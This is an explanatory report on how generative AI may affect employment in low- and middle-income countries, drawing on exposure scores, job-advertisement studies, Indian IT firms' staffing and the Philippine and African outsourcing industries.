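Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that poor countries may feel the harm from AI sooner than the benefits. An estimated 4.5 percent of jobs are open to automation and 16.2 percent to augmentation, but if many people in the second group can't use AI, the gap is smaller in practice than those figures suggest.

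The researchers measured internet access at home or in private life, but automation depends more on the employer's or client's access than on the worker's. An office in Dakar can automate a clerk's job whether or not she has internet at home, and a foreign client can replace a whole call center without using any local connection. For augmentation, the worker's access matters most when she is self-employed, as most workers in poor countries are. The general conclusion probably still holds, and may even be stronger, because office workers without internet at home can still lose their jobs to automation.

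Lack of electricity limits AI use in a similar way. Demombynes and his co-authors found that exposure to AI in low-income countries is lower in practice than in theory because many workers have no electricity. Power cuts also affect people who have a connection.

### Do people with the same job do the same tasks?

Surveys of workers suggest that the tasks within a job differ between countries, but the basic method treats an accountant in Accra as doing the same things as an accountant in Warsaw. Gmyrek and colleagues compared answers from 46 countries about how often people read, solve problems, use computers, deal with other people and do physical work. People in poorer countries spent less time on analytical work and more on manual work, even in jobs with the same title.

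The researchers then recalculated exposure using the tasks that workers reported. Scores fell most in developing countries. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka dropped sharply in the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose. Piotr Lewandowski and two co-authors reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with a different measure of exposure.

The adjustment is rough. The surveys in developing countries date from 2012 to 2016 and covered only towns and cities. The researchers also had to predict most of the task measures for those countries from whether people used a computer at work. Many offices have bought computers since the surveys, so exposure today may be higher than these figures suggest. The adjustment also doesn't separate automation from augmentation. It lowers exposure mostly because it assigns these jobs less analytical work, which AI is more likely to augment. A clerk who only copies forms might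 be easier to replace than one who also interprets them.

Garg and colleagues instead asked whether a firm in a particular country could sensibly automate a task, given the equipment, skills and costs there. Checking a land title, for example, is much easier to automate where the government keeps digital records than where the work depends on knowing the people in the local land office. In low-income economies, 43 percent of all tasks would count as exposed under American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 7 percent in high-income economies.

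Of the tasks that firms could automate, ordinary software, such as a payroll program that follows fixed rules, could handle more than half in low-income countries and about a quarter in high-income countries. AI plays an important part in about 35 percent of these tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70 percent in the richest. Many clerical tasks in poor countries could therefore have been automated before generative AI, but firms often still paid people to do them. This is some evidence that jobs can be exposed to automation for a long time without being lost, at least in firms that serve local customers.

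*Global Automation Atlas* is less encouraging about augmentation. It estimates that in every country, tasks where technology would mainly replace workers outnumber those where it would mainly help them. In roughly half of exposed tasks, either could happen, depending on how employers organize the work.

These estimates depend on a language model's knowledge of 124 economies. Its scores for tasks in South Sudan may partly reflect a general impression that poor countries lack technology. Garg and colleagues tested the scores against surveys of firms. Country-specific scores predicted firms' use of technology better than fixed scores did in 11 of 12 countries, and adding them improved predictions of AI use in 19 of 23 countries. However, the AI survey covered Europe, so it is weak evidence of how well the method works in Africa. The tasks also come from an American list, which describes street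 selling and small-scale farming poorly.

Adjusting scores for local conditions makes sense for a bookkeeper in Lagos whose clients are Nigerian shops, but much less for someone in Manila who answers calls for an American bank. The bank sets her tasks much as it would for an agent in Ohio, and it can replace her with software that runs in the United States, so unreliable power in the Philippines doesn't protect her job. American scores are therefore a better guide to offshored work, and country-specific scores probably make service exports look safer than they are.

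### Export jobs and money sent home

A background paper for the World Bank's report, by Hagen Kruse and Shu Yu, estimates that jobs linked to exports are more exposed to AI in high-income countries than elsewhere. In countries where most people work in farming or manufacturing, such as Ethiopia and Vietnam, these jobs have low exposure, so AI should bring only small gains in productivity and modest changes in employment. In Egypt, Ghana and Indonesia, many people have moved from farms into trade and similar services, and AI could augment more of the export-linked jobs than it could automate. Kruse and Yu expect exports there to grow moderately, creating more jobs.

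Overall, they expect AI to reinforce what each country is already good at. That would help Vietnam's factories but be less useful to a country like Ethiopia, which would like to export different things. The result is for whole economies, so Egypt may gain export jobs on average even if its call centers shrink. The World Bank separately names Egypt, Jordan and Morocco as vulnerable because they have tried to become regional centers for service exports.

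AI could also reduce the money that migrants send home. Murugan and colleagues accounted for this in their estimates by including AI exposure in the countries where migrants work. Tajikistan has an exposure score of 0.22, but in 2024 it received remittances equal to 48 percent of its GDP, most of them probably from Russia, which has a score of 0.30. Including remittances raises Tajikistan's score to 0.30, moving it from among the least exposed countries to well above the middle. Scores also rose for 17 of the 18 other countries where remittances exceed a tenth of GDP. In Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, remittances are about a quarter of GDP and come mostly from the United States.

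The size of the effect depends heavily on the weights. If remittances equal 48 percent of GDP, they make up about a third of Tajikistan's combined income from home and abroad. A simple weighted average of the scores would then be only about 0.25.

More importantly, the calculation assumes that migrants are as exposed as the average worker in the host country. Many migrants work on building sites, on farms or in other people's homes, where AI can do much less of the work. Their incomes could rise if AI makes the host country richer and it needs more builders and carers. AI could still reduce remittances, but these figures probably overstate the loss. It would matter most for countries that send software developers and accountants abroad.

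### Scores made with older models

Exposure scores go out of date quickly. An influential set that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024 rested on assumptions about what language models of the time could do, such as summarizing a medium-length document. The ILO scores are newer, but they reflect what workers and experts believed about AI by 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since.

Better models expose more jobs to AI, and they can also move a job from augmentation to automation. Suppose AI scores 0.8 and 0.7 on two of a junior accountant's tasks and 0.3 and 0.2 on the other two. The average is 0.5 and the spread is wide, so the job looks open to augmentation. If better models raise the scores to 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the average rises to 0.73, the spread shrinks by two-thirds, and the job looks open to automation. The World Bank's 16.2 percent therefore reflects what AI could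 do at one point in time, and some of those jobs may already belong with the 4.5 percent.

Research teams also disagree about which jobs are exposed. When the World Bank compared six sets of exposure scores, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.55 to 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. Clerks generally score as more exposed than bricklayers, but the ranking of similar office jobs can change a lot depending on which set is used.

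### How many jobs could be exposed by 2035

The World Bank made three projections for 2035, using data from 48 countries. It ranked occupations by their exposure scores and assumed that a fixed percentage of the remaining unexposed occupations would become exposed each year.

| Scenario | Assumption | Exposed jobs in low- and middle-income countries, 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate progress | 2.5 percent of remaining occupations become exposed each year | 25% |
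| Moderate progress and more office work | The same, while the mix of jobs moves toward that of rich countries | just over 30% |
| Advanced progress | 10 percent of remaining occupations become exposed each year, including manual ones | more than 50% |

The Bank considers moderate progress the most likely. In all three scenarios, the gap in exposure between rich and poor countries widens, from 11 percentage points now to between 16 and 27. Even in the second scenario, office work grows slowly, because the Bank assumes that poor countries would take 40 years to reach rich countries' mix of jobs.

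These are illustrations, since the Bank chose the rates of 2.5 and 10 percent instead of estimating them. They still show that better chatbots alone would expose few additional jobs in poor countries, because most jobs not already exposed are manual. Better chatbots would mainly make AI better at the office work it can already help with. To expose more than half of all jobs in these countries, AI would have to control machines that can sew, harvest and assemble.

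The advanced scenario is least reliable for this kind of work because it ranks jobs by their scores for generative AI, which are a poor guide to which manual jobs robots could do first. A sewing machine operator and a fruit picker both score close to zero, but the operator does a fixed task indoors while the picker climbs around trees. The scenario also ignores cost. It is hard to buy, power and repair a machine for less than the few dollars a day that a farmer in Malawi might earn.

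Robots could reduce poor countries' factory exports long before they reach those countries' own farms and workshops. Garg and colleagues estimate that machines doing physical work account for only about 5 percent of the tasks that firms in low-income countries could now automate, compared with about 25 percent in high-income countries. Capable robots would probably pay for themselves first in high-wage countries like Germany and the United States. Some clothing and electronics production might then move closer to its customers, and garment workers in Dhaka could lose their jobs even if their own factories still found it cheaper to employ people. Robots in the United States already seem to have eliminated some jobs in Mexico before 2015, and those machines were far less flexible.

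## Hiring data since ChatGPT

Exposure scores estimate what AI could do, so economists use job advertisements and payroll records to see whether employers are hiring fewer people. Most compare occupations before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the United States, young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has since fallen well behind their employment in other occupations. Economists have found no clear fall in job advertisements across poorer countries as a group, but they have found one in South Asia, where most of the data come from India.

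### Comparing occupations before and after ChatGPT

Suppose employers advertised 1,000 call-center jobs a month before ChatGPT and 1,100 afterward, while advertisements for machine operators rose from 1,000 to 1,450. If call-center advertisements had grown at the same rate, there would also have been 1,450 of them. The actual number is 24 percent lower (1,100 ÷ 1,450 = 0.76). This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, therefore gives a fall of 24 percent even though call centers advertised more jobs than before.

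With hundreds of occupations, economists estimate an equation like this:

log(advertisements for an occupation in a month) = occupation effect + month effect + β × (occupation's exposure) × (1 after November 2022, 0 before)

The occupation effect controls for lasting differences between occupations, such as clerk jobs always being advertised more than lawyer jobs. The month effect controls for anything that changes all hiring in the same proportion, such as a recession. With both accounted for, β measures how much the number of advertisements changed after ChatGPT for each extra unit of exposure.

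β measures the effect of AI only if advertisements for more and less exposed jobs would have grown equally fast without it. Nobody can observe that. Economists can check whether the two groups moved together before November 2022, but a match doesn't rule out some other event at about the same time that hurt office work more than manual work.

The method also assumes that AI has not changed hiring in the less exposed jobs. Suppose a company that used to advertise for 100 clerks and 100 drivers now advertises for 90 clerks and 110 drivers, because AI has saved it money. The method gives a fall of 18 percent for clerks (90 ÷ 110 = 0.82), although the company is hiring as many people as before.

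An occupation can be exposed to AI because AI can replace its workers or because AI can assist them. *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, a study of 285 million American job advertisements by Liu, Wang and Yu, therefore compares occupations that are similarly exposed but differ in how easily AI could replace the worker.

Job advertisements can also fall much further than employment. Suppose an office of 100 people loses 15 a year and wants to grow by 10, so it advertises 25 jobs. If AI lets it handle the extra work without growing, it advertises only 15, which is 40 percent fewer, and dismisses nobody. The people who would have filled the other 10 jobs lose out, and a young country has many such people.

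### Young workers in the United States

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gave 15 percent in July 2025.

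Older workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment rose by 6 percent in the whole sample and by 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations. The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them. Workers in exposed jobs did not start leaving or losing their jobs at a higher rate than others, and base pay hardly changed.

Beginners may be more vulnerable because much of what they know comes from courses and manuals, which AI models have also learned from. Experienced workers have more unwritten knowledge, such as how to calm a particular client. The American data fit this explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly use Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to do tasks for them. They found no similar decline where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

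They do not claim that AI caused the whole gap, and two of their checks weaken the case. When they compared only the most and least exposed groups, employment of young workers grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation cut this to about 9 points. AI could be why graduates fared worse, since it is good at what colleges teach, but the cause may be something else, such as disrupted education during the pandemic.

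The other problem is that the gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 2 points in the survey and 13 in the payroll data. But in professional, information and financial services, the gap is similar in both sources, at 21 and 23 points. Most of the difference between the sources comes from education, health care and public administration. Banks, insurers and technology companies buy much of the office work that India and the Philippines export, so the evidence is strongest in the industries that matter most to those countries.

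In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary for general readers, Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that their results were more sensitive to the choice of method when they compared jobs within the same firm. US government records offer some support. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), Tucker (2026) found that early-career hiring fell in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, though some of the trends may have started earlier.

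### Advertisements in 84 countries

In *Who Takes the Hit?* (2026), a background paper for the World Development Report 2026, Huang and co-authors ask whether the same thing is happening elsewhere. They use 555 million online job advertisements from 84 countries, collected by the company Lightcast and covering the start of 2021 to the middle of 2025.

Researchers divided occupations at the median according to how easily AI could replace the worker. In high-income countries, job advertisements for the more replaceable half fell by 5.8 percent on average relative to the other half, and the gap grew over time. This estimate accounts for differences in general exposure to AI and in sensitivity to interest rates. In middle- and low-income countries, the effect was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. That does not rule out an effect, especially where few employers advertise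 online.

Among countries with similar incomes, advertisements for replaceable jobs fell more where people used generative AI more, had spent longer in school, spoke better English, and worked more in digital services for export, according to a summary published by AMRO (2026), an organization that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies. India and the Philippines have unusually good English and unusually many workers in digital services for export, so an average for all poorer countries is a poor guide to either.

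Huang et al. suggest that slow adoption of AI has so far protected jobs in poorer countries. Low wages could have the same effect. Neither protection is likely to last if AI keeps getting cheaper and more people use it. The data end in mid-2025, and the American gap among young workers grew by about a quarter over the following year.

### South Asia

The World Bank (2025) studied South Asia separately in its October 2025 *South Asia Development Update*, using about 28 million Lightcast job advertisements from August 2020 to March 2025. It found much larger falls in advertisements than the average for poorer countries. The table gives the shortfall in advertisements after ChatGPT's release, relative to the comparison group. Each figure compares different jobs, so the figures are easy to misread.

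| Jobs | Compared with | Shortfall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-center agents | Machine operators | 24% | World Bank, October 2025 |
| Jobs requiring only secondary school, in highly exposed occupations (75th percentile) | Jobs with the same requirement in less exposed occupations (25th percentile) | 24% | Same |
| Entry-level jobs as exposed as a software developer's | Entry-level jobs as exposed as an electrician's | 21% | Same |
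| Business services, such as back-office and software work | All other jobs | 35% | Same |
| All jobs with high exposure (75th percentile) | All jobs with lower exposure (25th percentile) | 1.5% | World Bank's *South Asia Economic Update* (2026), April |
| The same, at affiliates of multinational companies | The same | about 3% | Same |

The Bank has also given a figure of about 20 percent for the white-collar occupations most exposed to AI and easiest for it to replace. Such occupations provide at most about 7 percent of South Asia's jobs, according to a World Bank summary, so the figure is weak evidence about the region's hiring as a whole. It is also not comparable with the 5.8 percent for high-income countries, which covers half of all occupations, so the two figures do not show that AI has hurt South Asia more.

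The 1.5 percent figure is probably so much smaller because it averages over all jobs. According to the World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?*, people are likely to remain essential in about 70 percent of South Asia's exposed jobs, such as teaching, law and medicine. Advertisements for highly exposed jobs like these followed much the same trend as those for less exposed jobs. The average therefore hides a large fall in a small group of occupations that includes software developers, accountants, proofreaders and call-center agents.

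Education seems to matter differently in South Asia than in the United States. In exposed occupations there, advertisements fell for jobs requiring only secondary school, but not for jobs requiring a degree. The workers affected have enough schooling to leave farming or manual work but lack the qualifications for the most secure office jobs. In the American data, exposed occupations with few graduates also had a gap, which extended to workers up to age 30. Experience may protect workers without degrees less than it protects graduates.

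The April 2026 study found that hiring slowed more at South Asian firms whose foreign customers were in industries highly exposed to AI. This is the most direct evidence so far that AI in rich countries could reduce hiring in poor ones. But many of the most exposed customers may have been technology and finance companies that cut spending in 2023 for other reasons.

A later result looks more hopeful. The World Bank's *South Asia Economic Update, October 2026* (2026) reports that business links between South Asian suppliers and American customers have grown faster since ChatGPT's release where both are in exposed industries. The Bank concludes that AI is creating new demand for South Asian firms. The April and October findings can both be right, since a supplier that uses AI can win more customers while hiring fewer people for each one. The number of business links does not measure the size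 of the new contracts or how many people work on them.

AI has also created demand for new skills. The share of South Asian job advertisements that mention AI skills rose from 2.9 percent in January 2023 to 6.5 percent in March 2025. These jobs offered about 28 percent more pay than others in the same occupation and place, compared with 12 percent more for jobs requiring general digital skills. But many of them are probably existing software jobs whose descriptions now mention AI. Within India, they are concentrated in a few cities, led by Bangalore and Hyderabad. The opportunity may be smaller elsewhere. In the first half of 2025, the share of advertisements mentioning AI skills was more than five times as high in high-income countries as in middle-income ones, according to Business Today's *India's white-collar workforce faces a different AI risk* (2026).

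### Interest rates, over-hiring and weak demand

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make firms cut investment and hiring, so they could explain some of the fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by adding a measure of how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates, which left the gap between the most and least exposed groups at about 18 points. The jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The measure captures effects on goods-producing industries better than effects on software firms, but the gap also kept growing after rates stopped rising and began to fall.

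Pandemic over-hiring is harder to dismiss. Demand for online services boomed, and firms hired many office workers, some of whom they later didn't need. In the American data, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The fall had reversed the earlier rise by late 2022 but continued for more than three years afterward, which over-hiring alone would not explain. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations is also about the same without computer occupations, and only slightly smaller without technology firms.

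The same test is not possible with the South Asian data because they start in August 2020, during the pandemic, and so include no normal period to compare the fall against. The World Bank's main equation also does not control for interest rates, so some of the 20 to 35 percent shortfalls may reflect technology companies returning to their earlier hiring plans.

Weak demand abroad is another possible cause of the hiring slowdown, since Indian and Filipino offices depend on foreign customers. The World Bank points out that India's exports of technology services kept growing rapidly while hiring slowed. Weak demand alone would have slowed both. However, firms that overhired in 2021 and 2022 could have served more customers with their existing staff, even without AI. AI has probably reduced openings for beginners in Indian office work, but the size of the effect is much less certain than in the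 United States.

American firms might also have hired fewer beginners at home because they moved the work abroad, in which case the jobs would have gone to countries like India instead of disappearing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that people can't do remotely, such as bank tellers and receptionists, so offshoring is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It could still account for some of the fall in software and back-office jobs.

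Another difficulty is that AI was already affecting hiring before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *AI and Services-Led Growth*, a study of advertisements on India's largest jobs website, found that service firms' demand for AI skills had been rising quickly since 2016. The study compared workplaces by how much new AI inventions were likely to affect them, rather than relying on a single date. Where demand for AI skills rose, employers advertised fewer other jobs and offered lower pay, especially for managers and professionals. Comparing hiring before and after November 2022 may therefore miss some of AI's effects.

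### People whom online advertisements miss

Close to 90 percent of workers in South Asia have informal jobs, which employers rarely advertise online. Data from online job advertisements therefore miss most of these hires, as when a family hires a cook or a builder takes on a cousin. The data also miss online freelancers, such as a graduate in Dhaka who writes product descriptions for American shops. AI might replace freelancers sooner than employees, because a client can stop ordering work without dismissing anyone.

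Many formal jobs are missing from the advertisements too. India's large software companies recruit graduates directly from colleges, so a cut in campus hiring may not show up in the data. An advertisement can also cover one vacancy or fifty. AI may inflate the count by making advertisements so easy to write that employers post jobs they have little intention of filling.

The growth of online job advertising may also exaggerate the shortfall for office workers. In South Asia, advertisements for the least exposed occupations roughly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025. Employment in those occupations surely did not, so much of the rise must come from employers starting to advertise online or from Lightcast collecting more of what they post. Software companies were probably advertising online already. If factories and building firms started later, advertisements for manual work would have grown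 faster than those for office work even without AI. But employers would have moved online gradually, so this is a weaker explanation for why the gap opened so soon after ChatGPT's release.

Household labor force surveys avoid these problems because they ask people whether they work, no matter who employs them. These surveys could show whether young graduates in Lagos or Karachi are taking longer to find office jobs, or taking informal work instead. But they need very large samples to follow one age group in one set of occupations. Even the main monthly survey in the United States was too small for Brynjolfsson and colleagues to measure the gap reliably.

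## Service exports in India, the Philippines and Africa

Outsourcing companies publish their revenue and staff numbers, which can show whether employment has also fallen as Indian job advertisements have declined. So far, the largest Indian companies have slightly fewer staff than at their 2022 peak, while the Philippine industry employs more people than ever. Revenue has grown somewhat faster than jobs in India, and the Philippine industry expects the same in the Philippines by 2028.

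Everyone who publishes these figures has a stake in them. Listed companies report to shareholders, who like to see sales rise without extra staff. Industry associations want tax breaks and new clients, and large job totals help them get both. Governments want to show that their plans are working. A count of workers also can't show how many more the industry would have hired without AI.

### India's largest software companies

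The five largest Indian IT services companies added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The comparison makes 2026 look stronger than it was, because Tata Consultancy Services, the largest of the five, laid off nearly 20,000 people in 2025.

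The table covers July to September 2026. The revenue figures are from EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026).

| Company | Change in staff | Revenue growth on the previous quarter | Graduates it expects to hire in the year to March 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | +4,258 | 0.5% | 25,000 |
| Infosys | +4,480 | 1.2% | 20,000 |
| Wipro | Large fall | 0% | At least 7,500 |

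At TCS and Infosys, staff grew slightly faster than revenue that quarter. A full year gives a better picture, because new graduates tend to start work in batches. Infosys had 332,542 employees at the end of September, only 551 more than a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%*, 2026). TCS's revenue rose 11 percent over the year in rupees (Malik, *TCS Reports Strong Q2 Earnings*, 2026), but the company earns most of its money in foreign currencies, so a weaker rupee probably explains much of the rise.

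The companies' accounts show a clearer change over a longer period. Between the September quarters of 2022 and 2025, TCS's revenue rose from about $6.9 billion to $7.5 billion, while its staff fell from about 616,000 to 593,000. Infosys's revenue rose from about $4.6 billion to $5.1 billion, and its staff fell from about 345,000 to 332,000. Revenue per employee rose by around 15 percent at both. US prices rose by about 9 percent over the same three years, so the real gain was modest. Pandemic over-hiring could account for some of that gain, since both companies had idle staff in 2022.

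Gaurav Vasu, who runs the market research firm UnearthInsight, told Business Standard that headcount still moves roughly in line with revenue. He expects the five companies to add 30,000 to 40,000 people this year, which he put at 3 to 4 percent of their staff, compared with industry revenue growth of 2 to 4 percent. But the five employ about 1.5 million people, so the increase would be closer to 2 or 2.5 percent. His figures are about as consistent with headcount growing slightly more slowly than revenue as with the two growing at the same rate.

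Graduate hiring has fallen much further than headcount. TCS hired about 100,000 graduates and Infosys about 85,000 in the year to March 2022, at the height of the boom. Together they plan to hire 45,000 this year, about a quarter as many. Wipro plans to hire another 7,500, so the three companies would hire one graduate for about every 460 Indians who reach working age this year.

Most of these openings exist because other people leave. Infosys took on 8,000 graduates between April and September, but its total staff grew by only about 4,500. About 12.7 percent of its IT services employees resigned over the past year, down from 14.3 percent a year earlier. If those rates apply to the whole company, roughly 42,000 people resigned, and the fall means about 5,000 fewer vacancies a year. Resignations tend to fall when people doubt they can find another job. TCS's resignation rate has also fallen,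 to 13.3 percent (Dhruvaraj 2026, *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*).

In India, experienced workers are losing jobs too. Neeti Sharma, head of the staffing company TeamLease Digital, said that companies were laying off more people than they replaced, especially those with five to 12 years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and basic technical support. She estimates that hiring for AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialized engineering is growing by about 16 percent a year, while overall IT hiring has fallen by 3 percent. TeamLease earns money by placing workers, so it gains when companies believe these skills are scarce. Still, the losses she describes differ from the American payroll data, in which young workers in exposed jobs did worse than older ones. Indian companies may find a 35-year-old tester easier to replace than a cheap new graduate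 they can train to use AI.

AI does not seem to have made the companies much more profitable. TCS kept its operating margin (profit as a share of revenue) at 24 percent and Infosys at 21 percent. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*, attributes that stability partly to AI. If a company completed the same contracts with fewer people at the same prices, its margin would rise, so steady margins suggest that either the savings are small or clients are getting much of them through lower prices.

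### Multinationals' own offices in India

The large IT companies employ only about a quarter of India's technology workers. Nasscom, the industry association, estimated that the whole sector had revenue of about $283 billion and 5.8 million workers in the year to March 2025. Revenue grew 5.1 percent and the sector added 126,000 jobs, an increase of about 2.2 percent. That is about one new job for every 190 Indians reaching working age, compared with one for every 50 in the industry's best year.

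Much of the recent growth has come from global capability centers, offices that multinationals own and staff themselves instead of paying a company like Infosys to do the work. A bank might run its fraud checks and write software from a center in Hyderabad. Nasscom and the consultancy Zinnov counted more than 1,700 centers in the year to March 2024, with about 1.9 million workers. Their workforce had grown by about 600,000 in five years, an average of 120,000 a year, which is close to the number of jobs the whole sector now adds annually. Zinnov advises companies that open such centers, so it has an interest in a high count.

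Flat headcount at Infosys does not show that foreign companies are buying less Indian labor, because some have moved the work, and sometimes the workers, into these centers, which they own. Nasscom and Zinnov put the centers' revenue at about $65 billion, but that figure is harder to interpret because most of it is what parent companies pay their own subsidiaries, at prices company accountants set with tax rules in mind.

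### The Philippines

The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and earned $40 billion, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), which cites the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP). Contact centers and similar back-office services employed 1.68 million of them, about 60,000 more than a year earlier. The industry's own count for 2020 was about 1.3 million.

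In July 2026, IBPAP cut its 2028 forecasts to 1.85–2.14 million jobs and $43.3–50.5 billion in revenue (Quiambao, 2026, *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*). Its president, Jack Madrid, described a move "from capacity to capability", in which the industry would measure success by the value each worker creates instead of the number of workers. The table also gives the revenue per worker that the forecasts imply.

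| Year | Jobs | Revenue | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.57 million | $32.5 billion | $20,700 |
| 2025 | 1.9 million | $40 billion | $21,100 |
| 2028, original target | 2.5 million | $59 billion | $23,600 |
| 2028, new high forecast | 2.14 million | $50.5 billion | $23,600 |
| 2028, new low forecast | 1.85 million | $43.3 billion | $23,400 |

Revenue and jobs in Philippine outsourcing grew almost equally fast between 2022 and 2025, by 23 and 21 percent. After inflation, revenue per worker probably fell. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) describes revenue that keeps rising while job growth slows, which is true of 2025, but the gap is still small. The article appeared in Nearshore Americas, a trade publication about outsourcing to Latin America, which competes with the Philippines for American clients.

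IBPAP now expects a smaller industry than in its original target, with about the same revenue per worker. But reaching even $23,400 per worker would require growth of about 3.5 percent a year, compared with 0.6 percent a year since 2022. If revenue per worker stays at its current level, the low revenue forecast would support about 2.06 million jobs, some 200,000 more than IBPAP expects.

Economist J.C. Punongbayan, writing in The Straits Times, thinks the cut partly corrects an overly ambitious target. Reaching 2.5 million jobs would have required growth of 9.6 percent a year, while employment grew by 3.7 percent in 2025. The best case now needs about 4 percent. The cut is more informative than the association's optimistic statements, because a group that wants to attract clients and investors has little reason to understate its future. In September, IBPAP was again emphasizing the top of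 its range, telling reporters that revenue would pass $50 billion by 2028 as more multinationals opened their own centers (Desiderio, 2026, *IT-BPM industry sees revenue exceeding $50 billion by 2028*).

Under the original target, the industry would have added 200,000 jobs a year, one for every ten Filipinos who reach working age. It would add 80,000 a year under the high forecast, or one for every 25, and lose about 17,000 a year under the low forecast.

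### What revenue without jobs is worth

Growing revenue still helps a country that needs jobs, because it brings in foreign currency to pay for fuel and medicine. How much it helps ordinary households depends on who receives the money. Suppose wages are half of the Philippine industry's revenue, or $20 billion in 2025. Under the low forecast, if pay per worker rose in line with revenue per worker, the wage bill would reach about $21.7 billion, although fewer workers would share it. If pay per worker stayed the same, the wage bill would fall to $19.5 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion. The difference would go to software suppliers, landlords and shareholders, many of them abroad.

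Higher pay for existing workers would support some jobs elsewhere, because they would spend more at businesses such as restaurants. But it would do little for young people who expected the industry to hire them.

### African countries that want to become hubs

Several African governments are trying to build service export industries like those in India and the Philippines. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* describes how countries in Sub-Saharan Africa have organized their plans around financial technology, outsourcing and IT instead of factories. These jobs are attractive because people who work remotely for companies in rich countries can earn two to four times as much as factory workers.

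Their industries are still small, and governments publish targets more readily than counts:

- **South Africa** has the largest English-language industry in the region. The industry's plan with the government aims for 500,000 new jobs by 2030. Totals for the sector can mislead because many of its call centers serve South African customers.
- **Egypt** set out in 2022 to create about 215,000 offshoring jobs by 2026, selling in Arabic, English and several European languages.
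- **Morocco** mainly serves French clients. Its digital strategy aims to raise offshoring jobs from about 130,000 in 2022 to 270,000 by 2030.
- **Kenya** has attracted large foreign operators. The South African company CCI Global opened a call center near Nairobi in 2024 with room for about 5,000 staff.
- **Ghana and Rwanda** seem to have jobs in the thousands, including technical support for foreign software companies.

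South Africa's target is the largest on the list, but even if the country met it, there would be fewer new jobs than people who reach working age in Sub-Saharan Africa every six days. Kenya's new call center has room for 5,000 people, while well over a million people in the country reach working age each year.

Service export jobs matter more in North Africa, where many graduates can't find work. The World Bank says youth unemployment exceeds 25 to 30 percent in some countries of the Middle East and North Africa and is concentrated among educated people. A call center that hires 1,000 graduates in Cairo may do more to reduce unemployment among graduates than its share of national employment suggests.

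Indian and Filipino companies began with simple tasks, such as typing records and answering standard questions, and took on harder work as clients came to trust them. AI is best at those simple tasks, so a new supplier in Accra would have to win harder work from the start, from clients who already know what companies in Manila can do.

On the other hand, new suppliers have no large workforce to retrain and can design their services around AI from the start. AI companies also buy labor. Kenyan workers, for example, label images and check text used to train AI systems. The World Bank finds that middle-skill work, such as data entry and analysis, makes up a larger share of AI-related job advertisements in developing countries, excluding China, than in rich countries. The labeling work could disappear quickly, though, because AI systems increasingly label data themselves.

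### What foreign clients buy

AI can reduce the amount of work clients send abroad by doing it for less than a worker in Manila. It can also increase it. Translation software lets a Japanese insurer use clerks in India who speak no Japanese, and cheaper services lead clients to order more. The effect on jobs can differ from the effect on revenue:

revenue = price per task × tasks sold

jobs = tasks sold × share that people still do ÷ tasks per worker

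Suppose AI takes over 30 percent of the tasks in a supplier's contracts, the supplier cuts its prices by 10 percent, and clients respond by ordering 25 percent more. If each worker handles as many tasks as before, revenue rises by 12.5 percent (0.9 × 1.25) and jobs fall by 12.5 percent (0.7 × 1.25). Orders would have to rise by 43 percent, rather than 25 percent, for the number of jobs to stay the same.

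The World Bank reports that some economists find AI increases the services that rich countries buy from poorer ones, some find no measurable effect, and some find that it replaces those services. Stapleton and O'Kane found an increase among British firms before 2019. In a 2026 background paper for the World Bank's report, Paulo Bastos and Gaurav Nayyar found no measurable effect on US services trade. Betai and Chen (2026) found that AI reduced outsourcing on online platforms.

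These results can all be right because the economists measured different things. Stapleton and O'Kane studied AI that mostly sorted and predicted, before chatbots could answer customers. Online freelancers do small, separate jobs that a client can give to a chatbot right away, while a bank's contract with an Indian supplier may run for years. Trade statistics also record payments rather than employment. If a US bank pays the same fee for processing the same invoices while its supplier in Manila uses half as many clerks, the trade figures don't change. A finding of no effect on trade is therefore weak evidence that jobs are safe.

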